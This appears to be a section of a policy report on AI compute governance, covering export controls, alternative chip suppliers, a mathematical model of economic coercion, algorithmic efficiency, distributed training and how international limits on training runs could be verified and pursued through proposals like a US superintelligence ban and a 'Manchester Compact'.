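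Of the three companies, only Anthropic openly defied the US government in 2026, and it had the weakest chokepoint. The Pentagon could buy models from Anthropic's competitors, and had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025. Anthropic was able to refuse because it didn't need the contract, and because a judge stopped the government from turning Anthropic's other suppliers and customers against it.

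## Whether alternative suppliers limit what one country can enforce

Smugglers, Malaysian data centres, Chinese foundries and downloadable models have each given someone a way around an American rule. Critics of export controls conclude from such cases that a national rule moves AI development instead of stopping it if buyers can turn to another supplier, country or method. This is largely true of finished models but much less true of the chips developers need to train the next ones, because alternative supplies of those chips are small and slow to grow.

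### The argument from alternatives

Alternatives can limit what a country can enforce even if they are worse than the original. Suppose a country stops selling AI chips to a rival. Some buyers get the chips through a third country, some move their work to a place where it is legal, and some find methods that need fewer chips. The rest become guaranteed customers for the rival's own chipmakers. The country that imposed the ban loses sales and knows less about what its former customers are doing. If the substitutes are good enough, the ban harms that country more than its rival.

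According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Lee Alexander's 2026 article *The efficiency shock in AI governance* argues that open-weight models make compute chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a few large cloud companies. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues more broadly that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

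Others point to the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. Lawfare argues that three years of controls on chips and lithography have not created a lasting one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead at 12 to 14 months before the controls tightened and at two or three months since then.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Downloads show which models people like to build on, but not what it took to train them. The narrowing gap would be strong evidence if Chinese developers had gone without American chips, but they bought H800s legally, smuggled H100s and rented servers in Southeast Asia. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been with no controls at all, or with controls that worked. Just Security acknowledges that restrictions on chipmaking equipment still impose "meaningful costs and delays".

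Moving abroad is also a limited way to escape enforcement. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia servers in Johor is still subject to American export law, which applies to the chips wherever they are. Few other governments have anything similar. As Ansari notes, a domestic AI rule doesn't bind a foreign company that sells nothing in the country. Relocation can therefore undermine a British or Brazilian regulator much more than the US Commerce Department.

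### Why compute looked easy to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) makes the best-known case for the other side. It argues that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models because officials can detect it, measure it and keep it from particular buyers, and because very few companies produce it.

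The 19 authors came from OpenAI, several universities and research institutes, and they disagreed about which policies were wise. They also listed the weaknesses that critics now emphasise: better algorithms and hardware would let people do more with fewer chips, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and controls would encourage smuggling and the growth of separate supply chains.

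Nearly three years later, the four properties have held to different degrees. Large sites are still visible, and Epoch AI could estimate the number of chips at Huawei's Horinger campus from satellite images. The supply of leading-edge chips is as concentrated as ever. Excluding particular buyers has worked less well, since chips have been smuggled into China. Measurement has had mixed success, since the American formula underrated the H20.

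Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do, because developers can improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it spends more computation on each answer. This makes training thresholds easier to avoid, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but has no equivalent threshold for running them. Chip controls lose less of their effect, because longer reasoning also requires chips.

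### How a small alternative weakens a supplier

How much an alternative supplier matters depends on what happens to a buyer that loses its main one. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a dominant country threatens to withhold an input unless foreign companies or governments do something they would rather not do. They will refuse if complying would hurt them more than losing the input, so the damage from a cut-off limits what the dominant country can demand.

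For an input that several foreign suppliers sell, the cost of obtaining it after a cut-off rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here s is the share of the buyer's spending that went to the suppliers it has lost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. If σ is 3, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's price relative to another's reduces the quantity the buyer purchases from the first, relative to the second, by about 3 per cent.

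The formula follows from how the model calculates the cost of the input. The cost depends on a sum with one term for each supplier, proportional to its share of spending. Removing suppliers with a combined share of s leaves 1 − s of the sum, and raising 1 − s to the model's exponent gives the factor by which the cost rises. With σ = 3, the exponent is −1/2, so losing suppliers that account for 99 per cent of spending raises the cost by a factor of 1/√0.01 = 10.

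| Share of supply removed | Cost multiplied by (σ = 3) | Cost multiplied by (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | No limit |
| 99% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Clayton and colleagues use a value of 6 for traded goods in general. The value of 3 for AI inputs, which are harder to replace than most goods, is only an illustration.

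A first small alternative supplier reduces a country's leverage much more than further diversification does. A buyer cut off by a complete monopoly can't get the input at any price. If other suppliers have even 1 per cent of the market, the buyer can get it at ten times the cost, and if they have 10 per cent, at about three times the cost. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security with little loss of trade by finding second sources for a few key inputs. ORF Middle East, a think tank, similarly urges middle powers to plan around "exit options" for AI models instead of picking one supplier.

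By the same arithmetic, the dominant country risks weakening itself with every threat, because each one gives its customers a reason to develop that first small alternative. In the model, a dominant country can end up with more power if it commits to using less of it, since others then feel safe depending on it. Washington did the opposite with the AI Diffusion Rule, telling more than 120 countries, including some that had never considered buying from anyone else, that it would ration their chips.

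Clayton and colleagues estimate national power from 2019 trade data for very broad sectors, so their estimates don't show how strong the United States is in AI chips. They acknowledge that these categories may hide narrower dependencies, such as reliance on Chinese rare earths.

### When the other suppliers can't expand

The formula makes the strong assumption that the remaining suppliers can sell more at the same price. If the buyer's spending stays the same and the only remaining supplier used to provide 10 per cent of its purchases, that supplier has to deliver ten times as much after the cut-off. If it used to provide 1 per cent, it has to deliver a hundred times as much.

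Suppose a buyer loses 90 per cent of its supply and σ is 3. If the other suppliers can expand freely, the buyer gets about 32 per cent as much useful input for the same money (1 divided by 3.2). If they can't expand at all, the model leaves it with

0.1^(3/2) ≈ 3 per cent

of what it had. Even if the suppliers' products were perfectly interchangeable, it would have only 10 per cent, whatever it was willing to pay.

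AI chips are much closer to the second case for now. Huawei, the main alternative to Nvidia, can't meet demand even in China, so a Gulf state or European cloud company that lost access to Nvidia couldn't simply order Huawei's Ascend chips instead.

Some apparent alternatives depend on the same suppliers further up the chain. Google's TPUs give Anthropic another option if Nvidia raises its prices, but they don't help a buyer that the US government has cut off, because Google is American and TSMC makes its chips as well as Nvidia's. A product is an alternative for that buyer only if the government has no control over any layer of its supply chain, and very few accelerators meet that condition.

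The dominant supplier gradually loses this protection as others build factories. The time this takes ranges from a few years for gallium recovery to perhaps decades for EUV machines.

### How better algorithms shorten a shortage

A developer can also get around a chip shortage by needing fewer chips. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts scores from many tests on a single scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

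This gives a simple estimate of how long a shortage delays a developer:

delay in years = ln(size of the shortage) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

A developer with a tenth of the compute has to wait until algorithms are ten times as efficient:

ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.30 / 1.79 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months. A hundredfold shortage would mean about 31 months. The result depends heavily on the estimate of progress, and if efficiency only tripled each year, the tenfold shortage would mean a delay of about 25 months.

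Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a rough test of the formula. It nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation. The formula implies a delay of 16 months, but Moonshot released the model only five months after GPT-5. If Epoch AI's compute estimates are right, a follower can catch up sooner than the formula suggests when another developer has already shown what works.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The abandoned American control on model weights, which started at 10²⁶ operations, would therefore not have covered most of them.

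None of this lets a follower catch up with a leader that is also improving. If both become six times as efficient each year and the leader keeps ten times the compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 15 months, but by then the leader has made another 15 months of progress. The follower closes the gap only if it improves faster than the leader or its share of compute grows.

The follower may also improve more slowly, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can test fewer ideas at a realistic scale. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower can borrow ideas that others publish, but leading developers now publish less. As AI models take over more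 of the research, a laboratory with fewer chips will also be able to run fewer of the models that do it.

A government might care less about who leads than about keeping one dangerous ability out of reach. For that purpose, efficiency is a much bigger problem, because the ability gets cheaper for everyone. If it takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after three years of sixfold gains it would take

10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³

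operations, an amount within reach of many universities and small companies. Control over chips then gives a government a few years to prepare, and the time it gains shrinks with each year that it doesn't use.

### Training over the internet

A group that can't assemble one large cluster could try to combine many small ones. This is hard because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging their results. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, each full exchange involves 144 gigabytes. The fastest links in an Nvidia server move that in about a fifth of a second, while a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection takes 19 minutes.

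Newer methods avoid most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more, then sends the others a compressed record of how its copy has changed. The sites average these changes to update the model, and all resume training from the updated version.

The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in November 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with up to 112 H100s on three continents. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, from a project called Templar, was probably the largest such run by early 2026. It had 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

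6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Kimi K2.5 used 12 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Scattered volunteers are therefore some way from training a frontier model. A more realistic worry is a company or state that combines several ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. The American remote-access rule has a similar weakness because it doesn't count together the chips a developer rents from unconnected companies.

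The number of chips needed limits how much training a developer can do on rentals below the rule's licensing threshold. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful training work perhaps 40 per cent of the time. To match Grok 4 in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 H100s, or more than 200 separate rentals of 700 chips, each just below the threshold. Better methods can link chips over longer distances, but they don't increase the number of chips available.

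### Which countries a coalition would need

One country's power over a supply chain grows sharply when it persuades the remaining suppliers to join it. South Korean companies, for example, have roughly 79 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory market, according to Akimitsu's figures. If South Korea acted alone and σ were 3, a buyer's costs would roughly double under the formula, assuming Micron could expand. If the United States joined in, the buyer would have no established supplier.

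A coalition that wants to deny a rival the best chips needs the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Germany also matters because of Zeiss's mirrors. Malaysia, Singapore and others would have to stop chips from being diverted to the rival. Most of the main suppliers already restrict some sales to China, though the Dutch dispute over the MATCH Act shows that this cooperation can be grudging.

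Even a perfect coalition of this kind couldn't stop China from training large models. Suppose immature software lets Huawei use only 20 per cent of the speed of its Horinger campus, the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, for training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take

10²⁶ / (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) ≈ 6.2 million seconds

or about ten weeks. Nobody can take these chips back. Any limit on the most advanced AI that is meant to hold worldwide therefore needs China's agreement as well as America's.

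Denying chips to other countries may help or hinder such an agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments' consent matters. But controls also push China to build its own chip industry, and other governments will find it harder to count chips from Chinese factories than from TSMC. A coalition that wants China to sign later has some reason to let it keep buying monitored foreign chips now.

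### How an agreement could be verified

Scher and Thiergart describe how the United States and China might check that neither is secretly training a model above an agreed size. Inspectors would first find the chips by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. They could count the chips at each site and install cameras, or rely on chips that report their own location. They would then ignore sites too small for a forbidden training run, although improvements in distributed training keep reducing the size of site they can safely ignore.

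The remaining sites would keep a register of what every chip did. Inspectors could take a sample of the recorded jobs, rerun them in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. Some of a site's work could remain unexplained, as long as the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

At 40 per cent efficiency, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million H100-hours a year, so its owner would have to account for at least 92 per cent of them. Accounting for that many might just be possible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar system of company logs to show how much compute goes into making models more capable. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

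An error of 6 per cent is much more serious for a whole country. Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. Six per cent of their yearly hours would be enough for about 15 forbidden runs. Inspectors would need better accuracy as the number of chips grew, or a way to show that the unexplained hours were too scattered to use together.

One way to do that is to limit the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group and slow links to the outside that can send text to users but can't support training with other groups. The low-traffic training methods behind Covenant-72B could get around such limits, so the limits would have to be strict.

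Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many agreements soon if they accepted intrusive inspections. Most of the less intrusive technology needs years of development. Ansari is more pessimistic about controls on how people run models, and rates none of 20 mechanisms as adequate against a state that operates its own data centres, though these ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. International agreements have an advantage because countries can set up a shared authority to check each other's technical certificates, which no country can do alone.

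Some companies have started on the parts they control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and promises access for outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would stay under a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve problems, so a company could presumably respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

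Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles he proposes, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The argument that alternative suppliers undermine limits is most convincing when the limits are voluntary, because a company that holds back can lose its customers to one that doesn't.

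### The American ban and the Manchester Compact

Two proposals from late 2026 take opposite approaches to dealing with other countries. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the act would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

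An American law could stop AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to stop only if Beijing told them to. Chinese developers could probably match today's public American models within months. After that, they would probably advance more slowly than the American companies would have, because China has far less compute and its developers would no longer have new American models to learn from.

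The US government could slow them further by tightening its chip controls at the same time. That might be politically difficult, because Nvidia would have lost some of its biggest US customers and would want to sell more abroad. A pause in the United States would therefore allow some time to reach an agreement with China, but it probably wouldn't lead to a permanent halt.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which participating governments would commit to human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

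The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on the compact because its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, which together supply most of what a frontier developer needs. Taiwan is the main supplier outside the group. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, and none of the four commitments limits how powerful a model anyone may train. Governments could sign the compact without giving up much, which makes it easier to agree on but less useful for restraining a country that wants to race ahead.

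China also has its own forum. *The Wrong Lever*, an essay by adakonig critical of American policy, reports that 29 countries founded the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2026. Countries that dislike one group's terms may be able to join the other, so rule-makers can face competition just as chipmakers do.
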